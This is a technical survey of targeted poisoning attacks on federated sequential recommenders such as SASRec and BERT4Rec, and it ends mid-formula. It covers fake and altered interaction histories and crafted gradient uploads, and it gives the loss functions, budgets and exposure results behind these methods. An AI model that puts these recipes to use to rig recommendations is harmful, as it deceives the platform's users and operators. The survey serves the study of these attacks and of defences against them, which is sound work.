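# Targeted poisoning attacks on federated sequential recommender systems and their detection

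## How a federated sequential recommender is trained and where an attacker enters

A recommender system ranks the items in a catalogue, such as films, games or products, by how likely a given user is to want them. A sequential recommender does this by predicting the next item from the user's interaction history, which is the ordered list of items the user has clicked, watched, played or bought. Companies normally train such models on a central server that holds everyone's histories. In federated learning, the histories stay on users' devices. Each device computes an update to a shared model from its own data, and a server combines the updates without seeing the data.

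The server therefore depends on updates that it cannot check against the data behind them. Someone who controls a few devices can send updates that distort the shared model. This is called poisoning. In a targeted attack, the attacker tries to get one chosen item, the target item, into as many people's recommendations as possible.

Most research on targeted poisoning attacks concerns federated recommenders that ignore the order of a user's interactions. The main attack built for sequential recommenders appears under different names in two preprint versions, *DV-FSR* (Qin, Luo and colleagues, 2024) and *DARTS* (Qin, Luo and Chu, 2025). Both use the same method, which combines two ways of raising the target item's score, so this report calls either version "the two-part attack".

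### Predicting the next item

Suppose a user has watched *The Godfather*, then *Toy Story*, then *A Bug's Life*. A sequential recommender should rank *Toy Story 2* high because the user's recent choices are animated films. If the user had watched them in reverse order, a crime drama might be the better guess. A model that keeps only the set of watched films cannot distinguish these two cases. Non-sequential models usually store a user vector (a learned list of numbers) for each user and compare it with a similar vector for each item. Sequential models instead compute a new representation of the user from the history each time.

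Qin and colleagues test their attack on two sequential models, SASRec and BERT4Rec, whose designers meant them for central training. Kang and McAuley (2018), in *Self-Attentive Sequential Recommendation*, introduced SASRec. It looks up each film of the history in an item-embedding table, where every item has one row of learned numbers, and adds a second vector that marks the film's position. Self-attention then replaces the vector at each position with a weighted mixture of the vectors at that position and the earlier ones. The model cannot draw on later positions, so it works strictly from left to right. The output at position *t*, written F_t, summarises the history up to that point, and the score of a candidate item *i* is the inner product

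$$r_{i,t} = F_t \cdot M_i$$

where M_i is the item's row in the same embedding table. A row thus has two functions: it shapes the summary when the item occurs in a history, and it sets the item's own score when the item is a candidate. Kang and McAuley found that separate tables for the two functions lowered accuracy on all four of their datasets, and that adding a stored user vector brought no improvement.

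BERT4Rec (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2019) trains by hiding some items in a user's history at random and predicting them from the items before and after. If *Toy Story* were hidden, it could use both *The Godfather* and *A Bug's Life*. To recommend an item, it adds a placeholder at the end of the history and predicts what belongs there. Some training examples hide only the last item, so that training is closer to this task. BERT4Rec also uses the same embedding table for input and output.

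Both models therefore divide into an item-embedding table and a sequence encoder, which is everything that turns the looked-up rows into a prediction. In the experiments on the two-part attack, each item's row has 64 numbers, so the table for a catalogue of 3,706 films holds about 237,000. All users share both parts, so a change to either reaches everyone.

### One training round

A client is one participating device, and in this literature one user. Training proceeds in rounds:

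1. The server sends the current embedding table and encoder to the participating clients.
2. Each client runs the model on its own history and computes a loss, a number that is large when the predictions are poor.
3. The client computes the gradient of the loss, which gives for every parameter the direction and rate at which the loss changes. It uploads one gradient for the table and one for the encoder, and keeps the history.
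4. The server combines the uploads, updates the model and starts the next round.

For local training Qin and colleagues use binary cross-entropy:

$$L = -\frac{1}{|D|}\left(\sum_{D^+}\log \hat{y} + \sum_{D^-}\log(1-\hat{y})\right)$$

Here D⁺ contains items the user chose, D⁻ contains items the user did not choose, |D| is the total number of items in both, and ŷ is the probability the model assigns to an item. If the model gives 0.6 to the film the user watched next and 0.1 to an unwatched one, the loss is −(log 0.6 + log 0.9)/2, or about 0.31. The loss decreases as the first probability rises and the second falls. Because each user has left most of the catalogue unwatched, clients usually sample from the unchosen items; the original SASRec draws one for each position in the history. An honest client therefore has no update to send for most rows of the table in a given round, which affects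 robust averaging.

This loss is no longer the strongest option. Sun and colleagues trained the original BERT4Rec with a softmax loss, which spreads probability over the whole catalogue, and *Turning Dross Into Gold Loss* (2023) notes that the loss can be chosen independently of the architecture. *Closing the Performance Gap in Generative Recommenders* (2025) reports that, in centralised tests, a softmax loss and some smaller training changes raised SASRec's accuracy by more than 50%. The attack experiments therefore use SASRec with an older training method, and we don't yet know how much that method affects the model's vulnerability.

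The formula by which the server combines uploads is the aggregation rule. The standard one is federated averaging, or FedAvg, from McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. When clients upload gradients, it amounts to

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta \sum_{k} \frac{n_k}{n}\, g_k$$

where w_t stands for all the model's parameters in round *t*, g_k for the gradient from client *k*, n_k for the number of training examples on that client, n for the total over the participating clients, and η for the step size. Strictly, McMahan and colleagues call this one-step version FedSGD and keep the name FedAvg for the case where clients take several training steps before the server averages the resulting models. Papers on recommenders use the terms loosely. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *PipAttack*, for instance, weight all clients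 equally. The weights are of some interest to an attacker: if the server relies on clients to report n_k, a long history counts for more, whether it is real or invented.

The attack also depends on which clients take part in each round. FedAvg normally draws a random fraction of clients, and Qin and colleagues describe their system this way, but their appendix specifies that every user uploads in every round, for at most 30 rounds. Six malicious clients among 6,040 then supply about a thousandth of an equally weighted average in every round. If the server drew 60 clients per round, only about one round in seventeen would include any of the six, but each malicious client drawn would supply a sixtieth of that round's average. The expected share is the same under both schemes, but random drawing concentrates it in a few rounds and gives honest clients many rounds in between to undo the damage.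 The published results cover only the case where every client takes part in every round.

### Where the attacker enters

Consumer federated recommenders are far more open than federated systems that link a few known institutions, such as companies that each hold their own customers' data. *A Scenario-Oriented Survey of Federated Recommender Systems* (Mi, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes the typical client as a single user's phone or laptop, in a system that may have millions of clients. Where anyone can register, each new account is a new client that can upload updates. *Poisoning Deep Learning Based Recommender Model in Federated Learning Scenarios* (Rong, He and Chen, 2022) models the attacker as someone who injects extra users. *Poisoning Federated Recommender Systems with Fake Users* (2024) does the same, with attack sizes between 0.03% and 0.5%. Both attacks target non-sequential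 systems.

In their experiments on the two-part attack, Qin and colleagues pick existing users at random from the dataset and treat them as malicious clients, whose data and uploads the attacker controls. This corresponds to taking over real people's devices. These clients have real histories, whereas an attacker who opens a new account has to invent a history or build one by using the service. An attack that works with real histories may not work as well with invented ones.

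The threat model, meaning what the attacker is assumed to know and be able to do, is otherwise fairly strict. The attacker has the training code, the current model (which the server sends to every participant) and the data on the malicious clients, and can change those clients' uploads at will. The attacker cannot see other clients' histories or gradients, or the aggregation rule. Qin and colleagues also want the attack to succeed when the attacker controls about 0.1% of clients, since they argue that nobody can control a large part of a service with millions of users.

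Earlier attacks on non-sequential federated recommenders often assumed that the attacker knew more. Zhang and colleagues let the attacker know which items are popular. *FedRecAttack* (Rong, Ye and colleagues, 2022) lets the attacker see a small portion of users' interactions, such as public likes and comments. Both assumptions are plausible because many platforms display bestseller lists and reviews, so a real attacker may well know more than the two-part attack requires.

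An attacker who controls a client can poison its data or its model update. In data poisoning, the attacker alters or invents the client's history and lets normal training run, so the upload is a gradient that an honest user could have produced. In model poisoning, the attacker writes the upload directly, usually by replacing the client's loss with one that measures the attacker's own goal, such as a high score for the target item, and uploading its gradient. The update then needs no plausible history behind it. Zhang and colleagues argue that model poisoning also takes fewer resources, because data poisoning needs many fake accounts or interactions, which lower the recommender's accuracy or leave a conspicuous trail of behaviour. The trail matters less in a federated system, because the server sees only the uploads and never the behaviour. The two-part attack combines both methods by changing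 one item in a malicious client's history and then computing a gradient from an attacker's loss.

Attacks also differ in purpose. An untargeted attack is meant to make recommendations worse for everybody. In *FedAttack* (2022), for example, malicious clients degrade the results of benign clients in a federated recommender. A targeted attack promotes particular items and should leave the rest of the service intact, since a visible drop in quality can prompt an investigation. Zhang and colleagues expect that demoting a competitor's item would work analogously.

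### Measuring exposure and accuracy

The standard measure of a targeted attack is the exposure ratio, ER@K. Rong and colleagues define it as the number of benign users whose top K recommendations contain the target item, divided by the number of benign users who have not yet interacted with that item. Two other measures show whether the recommender is still accurate. Experimenters hold back the last item in each user's history and have the model predict it. HR@K, the hit ratio, is the share of users for whom this item is in the top K. NDCG@K also depends on the item's rank. It is the average over users of a score that equals 1/log₂(r + 1) if the item is at rank *r* within the top K, and 0 if it is lower.

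In a group of ten benign users, two have already seen the target film, so ER is calculated over the other eight. If the film is in the top five for two of these eight, ER@5 is 2/8, or 0.25. If it is in the top ten for four, ER@10 is 4/8, or 0.5. HR and NDCG are calculated over all ten users. If the model ranks the held-back film first for one user, third for another, seventh for another and outside the top ten for the rest, HR@10 is 3/10, or 0.3. The three hits contribute 1, 0.5 and 0.33 to NDCG@10, which is 1.83/10, or about 0.18.

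Qin and colleagues rank the held-back item and the target item each against 1,000 randomly drawn items instead of the whole catalogue, which inflates all of these figures. A place in the top ten of such a list corresponds to roughly the top 37 of the full catalogue on their film dataset and roughly the top 51 on their games dataset. An ER@10 close to 1 therefore does not mean that nearly every user would see the target among ten recommendations. The figures can still be used to compare attacks, because the shorter list benefits all of them equally.

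The accuracy figures also raise some doubt about how well trained the attacked models are. Before any attack, the federated SASRec reaches an HR@10 of 0.106 on the film data with 1,001 candidates, where guessing would give 0.01. Sun and colleagues trained SASRec centrally on the same ratings, and it ranked the true next film first among 101 candidates for 23.5% of users. Ranking a film first among 101 is about as hard as ranking it in the top ten among 1,001, and Sun and colleagues' test was if anything harder because they drew the competing films by popularity. Differences in data preparation may explain part of the gap. Still, a less thoroughly trained model may be easier to manipulate than a well-trained one.

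### The two datasets and real deployment

The evidence on the two-part attack comes from two public datasets. MovieLens-1M contains about a million ratings of 3,706 films by 6,040 users, or about 166 per user. The Steam dataset, from the online games shop, contains 114,713 interactions between 3,753 users and 5,134 games, or about 31 per user. Kang and McAuley collected a much larger Steam dataset, with 334,730 users after filtering, so results labelled "Steam" are not always comparable.

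The papers state the attacker's strength as a percentage of users. In clients, these are small numbers:

| Share of users | MovieLens-1M | Steam |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 3 | 2 |
| 0.1% | 6 | 4 |
| 0.2% | 12 | 7 or 8 |
| 0.5% | 30 | 19 |
| 1% | 60 | 37 or 38 |

With so few malicious clients, the result of a single run may depend on which users' histories the random draw included. The same percentage also represents more clients on a larger service. With ten million users, 0.1% is ten thousand devices or accounts, and experiments on these datasets cannot show whether an attacker there would need the same share or could succeed with fewer.

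As far as the research literature records, federated sequential recommenders of that size are still hypothetical. *A Systematic Survey on Federated Sequential Recommendation* (Li, Qin and colleagues, 2025) reports success in many applications, but its examples are research systems. Mi and colleagues find that work on federated recommendation in general has kept to basic tasks, and that this severely limits deployment. Research on federated sequential recommenders continues. *Federated Recommender Agents* (2026) uses federated versions of SASRec and BERT4Rec as baselines, and *Empowering Contrastive Federated Sequential Recommendation with LLMs* (2026) cites PTF-FSR, a design in which clients exchange predictions instead of model parameters.

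The best-documented live trial is small and uses a non-sequential ranking model, which ignores the order of interactions. In *Beyond Centralization*, Slokom and Bellogin (2026) ran a federated film recommender for 53 days with 22 participants and a catalogue of 8,807 titles. They believe it is among the first live deployments. To protect privacy, the system limited the size of each update and added random noise before averaging. The size limit also restrains a malicious client. A single such client would be 4.5% of the participants, many times the share that the simulated attacks assume.

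## Poisoning with fake or altered interaction histories

The weakest attackers can change only the interaction histories of malicious clients. They can inject fake users with invented histories, or they can alter the histories of real users, a method researchers call profile pollution.

Nearly all the research on these attacks concerns centralised sequential recommenders, where the attacker adds false histories to one large training set. The only test on a federated sequential recommender used a very simple method, Random Attack, which had almost no effect. The centralised research helps explain that result and suggests how a more effective attack might work.

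### How a false history promotes an item

Suppose an attacker wants to promote an obscure animated film and invents a user who watched *Toy Story*, then *A Bug's Life*, then the target. At the last step of training on this history, the model has to predict the target from the two earlier films. With SASRec and binary cross-entropy, one training step changes the target's row in the embedding table, M_T, to

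$$M_T + \eta\,(1-p)\,F$$

where F is the model's summary of the two earlier films, p is the probability it gave to the target, and η is the step size. The row moves towards the summary. If a real user's history has the summary F′, the target's score for that user changes by

$$\eta\,(1-p)\,F \cdot F'$$

The product F · F′ is large when the model represents the two histories similarly. The fake user therefore promotes the film mainly to people who have also just watched animated films, and may lower its score for others. The sequence encoder also changes, but the formula leaves this out. Zhao, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Diversity-aware Dual-promotion Poisoning Attack on Sequential Recommendation*, derive the same kind of movement for another common loss.

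Training on real users' histories has the opposite effect. Whenever training samples the target as an item that a real user did not choose, it subtracts ηp times that user's summary from the target's row. Each subtraction is small while p is small, but there are many more real users than fake ones. To reach a large audience, an attacker needs either many fake histories or a few that resemble those of many real users.

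### Writing varied fake histories

Zhao and colleagues designed their dual-promotion attack to get more effect from a limited number of fake users. It targets centralised sequential recommenders. The attacker cannot see the recommender's parameters but can read part of the real data, such as public product reviews. The attacker trains a surrogate, its own substitute for the recommender, on 10% of the real interactions and uses it to generate the fake histories.

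The surrogate generates a history one item at a time. It starts from a random item, lists the items most likely to follow, adds one of them and repeats. The attacker also trains the surrogate to favour the target, so without some correction the target appears repeatedly in the histories. These repeats are conspicuous because few real customers buy the same product five times in a row. They also teach the model nothing useful about people who have never bought the target, and they take up places that could have linked it to other items.

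To prevent this, the attack scores each partial history *s* by

$$r(s) = \frac{1-\lambda}{|s|}\sum_{i \in s}\hat{y}_{i} + \lambda\, f_{div}(s)$$

where ŷ_i is the surrogate's score for item *i*, |s| is the number of items so far, and f_div is the average distance between the embeddings of every pair of items in the history. The weight λ sets how much variety counts. With λ too low, the histories become repetitive. With λ too high, they become a jumble from which the model learns no link between the target and related items. The procedure also skips any item that the history already contains, so the target can occur only once. A simple version always adds the item with the best score, while a slower version, beam search, develops several candidate histories in parallel and keeps the best. The attacker then retrains the surrogate on the real and fake histories together, writes new ones, and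 repeats until the results stop improving.

"Dual promotion" in the name refers to the loss used to train the surrogate. Older attack losses reward any increase in the target's lead over the items a user would otherwise see, which pushes those items' scores down and lowers accuracy. Zhao and colleagues instead minimise the squared difference between the target's score and the scores of the user's top items, which they describe as promoting both. The squared loss alone also lowers the top items' scores while the target is behind, but it stops doing so once the scores are equal, and the ordinary recommendation loss supports the user's real preferences throughout. Another term pulls the target's embedding towards those of the top items and away from those of the rest of the catalogue.

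Zhao and colleagues tested the attack on three Amazon purchase datasets of 19,412 to 35,598 users each. They added 1% as many fake users as real ones, or about 224 on the Beauty dataset, averaging about nine purchases each. They chose the target from the least popular items. The table shows the share of real users whose top ten recommendations included the target when the attacked model was SASRec.

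| Attack (centralised SASRec, 1% fake users) | Beauty | Sports | Toys |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.01% | 0.03% | 0.02% |
| Random Attack | 0.01% | 0.04% | 0.07% |
| Strongest earlier attack | 3.51% | 2.98% | 4.30% |
| Dual-promotion attack with beam search | 4.29% | 5.94% | 4.66% |

Against CL4SRec, a model that differs from the surrogate, the attack still put the item in the top ten for 3.2% to 4.3% of users. These are large gains for an item that almost nobody saw before, but more than nine in ten users still did not see it.

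Variety seems to help on two of the three datasets. With the simple version of the attack on SASRec, removing the diversity score reduced exposure from 4.0% to 3.3% on Beauty and from 5.5% to 4.6% on Sports. The effect on Toys is unclear because the paper gives two figures for the full attack, 4.4% and 4.0%, and the result without the diversity score, 4.1%, falls between them.

The evidence that the dual-promotion attack is harder to notice is weaker. On Beauty, it reduced the share of users whose true next purchase was in the top ten from 7.70% to 7.32%. Random Attack, which promoted nothing, reduced it to 7.30%, and also reduced accuracy slightly more than the dual-promotion attack on the other two datasets. Adding any false histories apparently reduces accuracy somewhat, so an operator could learn little from a small loss of accuracy about whether an attack had succeeded.

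### Altering real people's histories

Profile pollution, or altering a person's interaction record, can distort that person's recommendations without affecting anyone else's. If the altered record also enters the training data, it can change the model for everyone. In *Potent but Stealthy*, Su, Nan and colleagues (2025) study this training-data attack in centralised sequential recommenders. Their method, CREAT, replaces one or two items in a real history with the target item. The attacker must know the model's architecture and loss, or have a good copy of the model.

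In CREAT, a small network called the masker learns from rewards, by trial and error, which items to replace. One reward is higher when the target differs strongly from the items before and after it, whereas the dual-promotion attack places the target among items that suit it. The factor (1 − p) in the formula above may explain the difference. Training changes the model most when the model gave the target a low probability, so an attacker with a single edit gains little by putting the target where the model would have predicted it anyway. Another reward favours edits that leave dissimilar stretches of history around the target, so that the model links it to several interests.

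A third term measures how much the altered history differs from the original, both as a whole and in short runs of neighbouring items. The masker first learns without any limit on this difference. In a second stage, a penalty applies when the difference exceeds a limit, which the method adjusts by comparing groups of 32 trial edits.

Su and colleagues tested CREAT on MovieLens-1M, MovieLens-20M and Amazon Beauty. They attacked BERT4Rec and NARM, an older recurrent model that reads a history item by item. The attacker could alter the histories of 10% of users, replacing at most two items per history in the MovieLens datasets and one in Beauty. The figures below give the share of users who had a target item of medium popularity in their top ten recommendations.

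| Centralised model and dataset | No attack | Random items | Strongest rival | CREAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NARM, MovieLens-1M | 1.7% | 5.6% | 10.7% | 14.3% |
| NARM, Beauty | 0.3% | 1.0% | 7.5% | 15.0% |
| NARM, MovieLens-20M | 2.2% | 20.8% | 22.1% | 30.4% |
| BERT4Rec, MovieLens-1M | 1.3% | 5.6% | 10.7% | 14.9% |
| BERT4Rec, Beauty | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.1% | 26.0% |
| BERT4Rec, MovieLens-20M | 0.5% | 16.3% | 24.3% | 26.3% |

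CREAT gave target items the highest exposure in every case. Su and colleagues state that it beat the best rival by over 20% on all measures, but its lead was about 8% for BERT4Rec on MovieLens-20M. Unpopular items, which a real seller would be more likely to target, were harder to promote. On MovieLens-1M, their exposure reached 4.5% with NARM and 7.1% with BERT4Rec.

It is difficult to tell which part of CREAT produces the gain, because the complete attack's exposure on Beauty with NARM is 56% in the tests that remove one reward at a time but 15% in the main results. In those tests, removing the limit on drift raised exposure every time, so an attacker who wants inconspicuous edits has to accept a weaker effect.

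Su and colleagues prefer profile pollution because injection needs many fake accounts, which they consider impractical. That argument is hard to reconcile with the scale of their own attack, CREAT, which changes one purchase for each of about 2,236 real users in the Beauty dataset. Zhao and colleagues, working with a dataset of the same size from the same source, used about 224 fake accounts with some 2,000 invented purchases in total. The two attacks use nearly the same amount of false data, but CREAT has to reach ten times as many users, all of them real. Their exposure figures are not comparable because the models and the popularity of the targets differ.

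### Language-model and generative recommenders

In 2026, researchers extended this work to newer kinds of centralised sequential recommender, some of which give a language model the user's history as text, including item titles. *Prompt-Unknown Promotion Attacks against LLM-based Sequential Recommender Systems* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combined fake histories with a rewritten title for the target item. With about 800 fake accounts on the Beauty dataset, equal to 2% of real users, the attack raised the target only from roughly 1 in 10,000 top-ten lists to 4 in 10,000. On a dataset of books, the target never entered the top ten.

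Generative recommenders give each item a short code and produce the code of the next item piece by piece. *AlignPoison* (Zhang, Duan and colleagues, 2026) compares two kinds of fake history on such a model, and the comparison is also relevant to older models. In both cases, the fake histories equalled 1% of the training data. When each consisted of random items followed by the target, the share of test histories for which the target reached the top ten rose by 0.1, 0.0 and 1.3 percentage points on datasets of industrial supplies, office products and short videos. When every fake history had the same popular item directly before the target, the share rose by 43.3, 33.5 and 9.8 points.

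Both cases used the same number of fake histories and differed only in the item before the target. All the test histories ended with that popular item, so the result applies to its buyers or viewers, not to users in general. For them, a consistent link between that item and the target mattered far more than how often the target appeared.

### Random Attack in a federated sequential system

Qin and colleagues compared the two-part attack with Random Attack in their federated tests. Random Attack is pure data poisoning, in which each malicious client has a fake history made up of the target and randomly selected items.

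The attacker controlled 0.1% of clients in the SASRec tests, which is six on MovieLens-1M and four on Steam. BERT4Rec was harder to attack, so its tests used 1%, or 60 clients on MovieLens-1M and about 38 on Steam. ER@5, ER@10 and ER@20 were zero for both models on both datasets. Because the candidate lists were shortened, an ER@20 of zero means that no user had the target in roughly the top 74 films or the top 103 games of the full catalogue.

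The attack had a slight apparent effect only at ER@30, and only in the 2025 version of the paper. For SASRec on MovieLens-1M, ER@30 was 0.0035 with the attack and 0.0021 without it, a difference of about eight users. On Steam it was 0.0036 with the attack and zero without it, a difference of about 13 users. In the 2024 version, Qin and colleagues give zero for all of these figures. Accuracy did not fall, and SASRec's HR@10 on Steam rose from 0.314 to 0.331. Four malicious clients among 3,753 are very unlikely to have improved the recommender, so this rise probably reflects variation between runs.

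Qin and colleagues attribute the failure to the small number of malicious clients. This is plausible for SASRec on MovieLens-1M, where the average film has about 270 ratings and six fake viewers barely change an obscure film's standing. The centralised results are consistent with this explanation. Random histories had no effect with 1% fake users in the Amazon tests, but random items had a clear effect on the film datasets when Su and colleagues let the attacker alter 10% of histories.

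With BERT4Rec on Steam, the target was in the top 30 for no users, while a game placed at random in the test list would be there for about 3% of them. The number of fake interactions alone does not explain this result. The average game in the dataset has about 22 interactions, and the 38 or so malicious clients gave the target more than that if each chose it once. One possible reason, suggested by the generative experiment, is that random items give the model no consistent sign of when the target should follow. Training may also have been too short, at no more than 30 rounds, for the model to learn from so few examples. No published test separates these explanations.

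### Stronger history attacks in a federated setting

The federated result therefore covers only one careless way of inventing histories. Nobody has published a federated test of the dual-promotion attack, CREAT or the attacks on generative models. Qin and colleagues also left out the bandwagon attack, which pairs the target with popular items, because they assume the attacker does not know which items are popular. This omission may matter little at small budgets, since the bandwagon attack reached at most 0.08% of SASRec users in the Amazon tests.

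Some of the centralised attacks would be hard to use unchanged in a federated system. The dual-promotion attack uses 10% of all real interactions to train its surrogate and to estimate what real users like. Under the threat model of Qin and colleagues, an attacker with six clients on MovieLens-1M has only six histories. CREAT could in principle run on those clients, but its tested budget of 10% would require control of 604 devices.

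In other respects, a federated attacker is better placed than one outside a centralised service, who has to build a copy of the model. *Practical Data Poisoning Attack against Next-Item Recommendation* (2020), an early example, used a simulated recommender to plan its fake histories.

*Black-Box Attacks on Sequential Recommenders via Data-Free Model Extraction* (2021) copied a recommender from its output alone, without any training data. On MovieLens-1M, about 75% of the items in the copy's top-ten lists matched the original's, which was close enough for an attacker to use the copy to plan both fake-user and profile-pollution attacks.

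A federated client needs no such copy because it already has the current model. The attacker can query that model unobserved, as many times as needed, and use its predictions to generate plausible histories, much as with a surrogate. The attacker can also revise the fake histories between rounds, whereas the centralised attacks fix theirs before the final training. Because the server never sees the histories, much of the disguise used in the centralised attacks would be unnecessary, although more varied histories might still be more effective.

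## Gradient attacks designed for recommenders that store a user vector

An attacker who uploads a crafted update can move the target item's embedding directly, so the attacker does not need an interaction history that leads the model to that item. The attacker still has to work out which direction raises the item's score for most users. That direction depends on the users' tastes, which stay on their devices.

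Between 2021 and 2026, researchers published several attacks that get round this by finding substitutes for the users the attacker cannot see. All of these attacks were designed for federated recommenders that ignore the order of interactions, and none of the results below comes from a sequential model. Mi and colleagues sort federated recommenders into four areas of application and list attack and defence as a topic only for collaborative filtering, which predicts a user's taste from overlaps with other people's choices.

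### The missing user vectors

In these systems, each device keeps its own user vector and updates it locally. The server distributes the item embeddings. In matrix factorisation, the simplest of the models, the score of item *j* for user *i* is the dot product of the user vector u_i and the item embedding v_j. In Neural Collaborative Filtering (NCF), a small neural network computes the score from both vectors, and all users share that network too.

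The attacker wants a high exposure ratio, but cannot use it as a training loss. It stays constant until the target overtakes another item in somebody's list, and then it jumps, so it has no useful gradient. The attacks therefore minimise a smooth loss that falls as the target's score rises. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing the Popular Item Embedding Based Attack in Federated Recommendations*, write the problem in a general form. For a dot-product model whose scores pass through the sigmoid function σ to become probabilities, the loss and its gradient are

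$$\tilde{L} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log \sigma(u_i\cdot v_T), \qquad \frac{\partial \tilde{L}}{\partial v_T} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i)\,u_i$$

where v_T is the target's embedding, n is the number of benign users, and p_i is the probability that the model gives the target for user *i*. A training step moves the target towards a weighted average of the user vectors, in which users who currently rank the target low count for most. This is the same movement that a fake history produces in SASRec, with a stored user vector in place of the summary F.

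Suppose three users have the vectors (1, 0), (0.8, 0.6) and (0, 1), and the model gives the target a probability close to zero for each. The average of the vectors is (0.6, 0.53). A step of size 1 adds this average to the target's vector, which raises the three users' scores for the target by 0.6, 0.8 and 0.53. The score drops by 0.6 for a fourth user at (−1, 0), whom the attacker did not consider.

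The attacker needs only this average, so a rough picture of the user population may be enough even if it is wrong about every individual. The attacker must act one round at a time, because nobody can predict what honest clients will upload later. Some of those uploads work against the attack, because honest clients sometimes sample the target as a negative example, meaning an item their user did not choose. With four negative samples per rating, as in several of these experiments, roughly 15% of clients on MovieLens-1M, or about 900, would sample any given unwatched film.

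### Estimating users from public interactions

FedRecAttack (Rong et al., 2022) requires the most knowledge because it relies on users' public interactions. The attacker takes the current item embeddings from the server and holds them fixed. The attacker then trains a user vector for each real user with the ordinary procedure, but only on that user's public interactions, so most of the data is missing.

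The attack then compares the target's score with that of the lowest-ranked other item in the user's top K. If *x* is that item's score minus the target's, the loss for the user is

$$g(x) = \begin{cases} x & \text{if } x \ge 0 \\ e^{x}-1 & \text{if } x < 0 \end{cases}$$

If the last film on the list scores 2.0 and the target scores 0.5, the slope of g is 1 and the attack pushes the target's score up at full strength. Once the target reaches 4.0, the slope has fallen to 0.14. The attack therefore brings the target just inside the list and pushes it only weakly after that. Rong and colleagues consider this the main reason the attack has little effect on accuracy.

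The loss also lowers the scores of items that the target has to overtake, so the full poisoned gradient covers many rows of the embedding table. An honest client typically updates about 60 rows, so an upload with far more would look odd. Each malicious client therefore sends the target's row and up to 59 others, with a limit on the size of each row. The attacker subtracts what that client sent and passes the remainder to the next client.

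On MovieLens-1M with matrix factorisation, the attack put the target in the top five for 97% of eligible users when the attacker controlled 3% of clients, or about 180. It used a public 1% of the interactions, fewer than two ratings per user. Without public interactions, exposure was zero on all three datasets, even when the attacker controlled 5% of clients. On the smaller MovieLens-100K dataset, with 943 users, increasing the attacker's share of clients from 2% to 3%, or by about nine clients, raised exposure in the top five from 0.4% to 69%.

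The same experiments include fake-history attacks on a federated non-sequential model. On Steam, with 5% of clients, an attack that paired the target with the most popular items put it in the top five for 72% of users, compared with 0.2% when the companion items were random. Tests that use only random histories can therefore underestimate what data poisoning can do in a federated system. On MovieLens-1M, the attack with popular items reached only 4% of users. Rong and colleagues observe that sparser datasets, such as Steam, are easier to attack.

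### Making the target resemble a popular item

PipAttack (2021) was the first targeted attack of this type on a federated recommender. The attacker uses knowledge of each item's popularity instead of knowledge of users. Recommenders tend to give popular items high scores for almost everyone. In a dot-product model, the embeddings of popular items therefore point in a similar direction to many user vectors, so the attacker can move the target item's embedding in that direction without knowing any user.

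The attacker trains a popularity estimator, a model that predicts an item's popularity level from its embedding. The attacker then changes the target item's embedding until the estimator classifies the item as popular.

Explicit Boosting, a separate component of PipAttack, requires no outside knowledge. It raises the target's score for each malicious client's own user vector. In a dot-product model, this moves the target towards those vectors, which raises its score for real users only to the extent that they resemble the malicious clients. Later researchers often use Explicit Boosting alone as a baseline because it is the part that an attacker without popularity data could still run.

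In Rong and colleagues' 2022 comparison on MovieLens-1M, the full PipAttack put the target item in the top five for 95% of users when the attacker controlled 10% of clients, or about 604. Explicit Boosting alone put it there for no users at 10% and all users at 20%. PipAttack also appeared to greatly reduce recommendation accuracy, with an HR@10 of 0.438 under attack and 0.594 without it.

A difference in the experimental set-up would explain this loss of accuracy better than damage from the attack. With 10% malicious clients, Explicit Boosting promoted nothing, yet its HR@10 was almost the same, at 0.443. PipAttack's HR@10 also barely changed as the share of malicious clients rose from 10% to 40%. In the 2025 tests by Zhang and colleagues, which used 5% malicious clients and no popularity data, PipAttack lowered HR@10 on the same dataset only from 61.3% to 61.0%.

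### Random vectors and hard users

In a second 2022 paper, Rong and colleagues removed the need for outside knowledge. Their first attack, A-ra ("random approximation"), draws ten vectors from a normal distribution centred on zero and treats them as users. It minimises the average −log of the target's predicted score over these vectors, then uploads the gradients for the item embedding and the shared network. They reason that training tends to spread user vectors in all directions, so random directions may be a fair sample.

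Their second attack, A-hum ("hard user mining"), concentrates on the users whose honest training pushes the target down. It starts with the same random vectors but first adjusts each vector *p* to minimise

$$-\log\bigl(1-\Upsilon(p, v_T)\bigr)$$

where Υ(p, v_T) is the model's score for the target. After 30 small steps, the vectors represent imaginary users who are less interested in the target than before. The attack then raises the target's score for these harder cases.

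Rong and colleagues tested both attacks on NCF, promoting the least popular item in each dataset. On MovieLens-1M with 0.5% malicious clients (30 clients), both attacks soon put the target in every eligible user's top five. With 0.1% (six clients), exposure under A-ra peaked at 45% and ended at 23%. Under A-hum it rose more slowly, peaked at 100%, and ended at 57%. The decline suggests that honest clients gradually undo the attack when few malicious clients take part, so measured exposure can depend considerably on the training round.

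Random vectors are much less useful against a dot-product model. The attacker is as likely to draw a vector as its opposite, and a change that raises the target's score for one lowers it for the other by the same amount. The average loss over such pairs is lowest when the target's embedding is zero, so A-ra has no direction in which to promote the item. NCF instead concatenates the user and item vectors, so the item's part adds the same amount in the first layer whoever the user is. The attacker can therefore look for a change to the target that raises its score for almost any user vector.

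Tests by Zhang and colleagues are consistent with this. With 5% of clients malicious on MovieLens-1M, A-ra put the target item in the top ten for every eligible NCF user but for no matrix factorisation user. A-hum did so for every NCF user and 13% of matrix factorisation users.

### Synthetic users and rival items

Random user vectors may not resemble any user the model has learned. *Manipulating Federated Recommender Systems* (Yuan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) introduces PSMU, an attack that trains the vectors instead. A malicious client picks 30 random items, excluding the target, and treats them as a synthetic user's choices. It trains a user vector on those items while keeping the shared model fixed, then calculates how to change the target so that the model would recommend it to this user. The client picks new items each time it participates, so a few clients can simulate many users.

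The synthetic users are useful because of popularity bias. Yuan and colleagues compared the ten items recommended most often to synthetic users with the ten recommended most often to real users. On MovieLens-1M, the lists shared nine of the eleven items that appeared in either, a Jaccard index of 0.82. On a dataset of Amazon music purchases, the two lists were identical. Because the comparison covers only the most frequent recommendations overall, it does not show that a synthetic user resembles any particular person. A target item that can compete with those popular items may still be recommended to both groups.

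The attack loss for one synthetic user is

$$\sum_{j \in C}\sigma(r_j - r_T)$$

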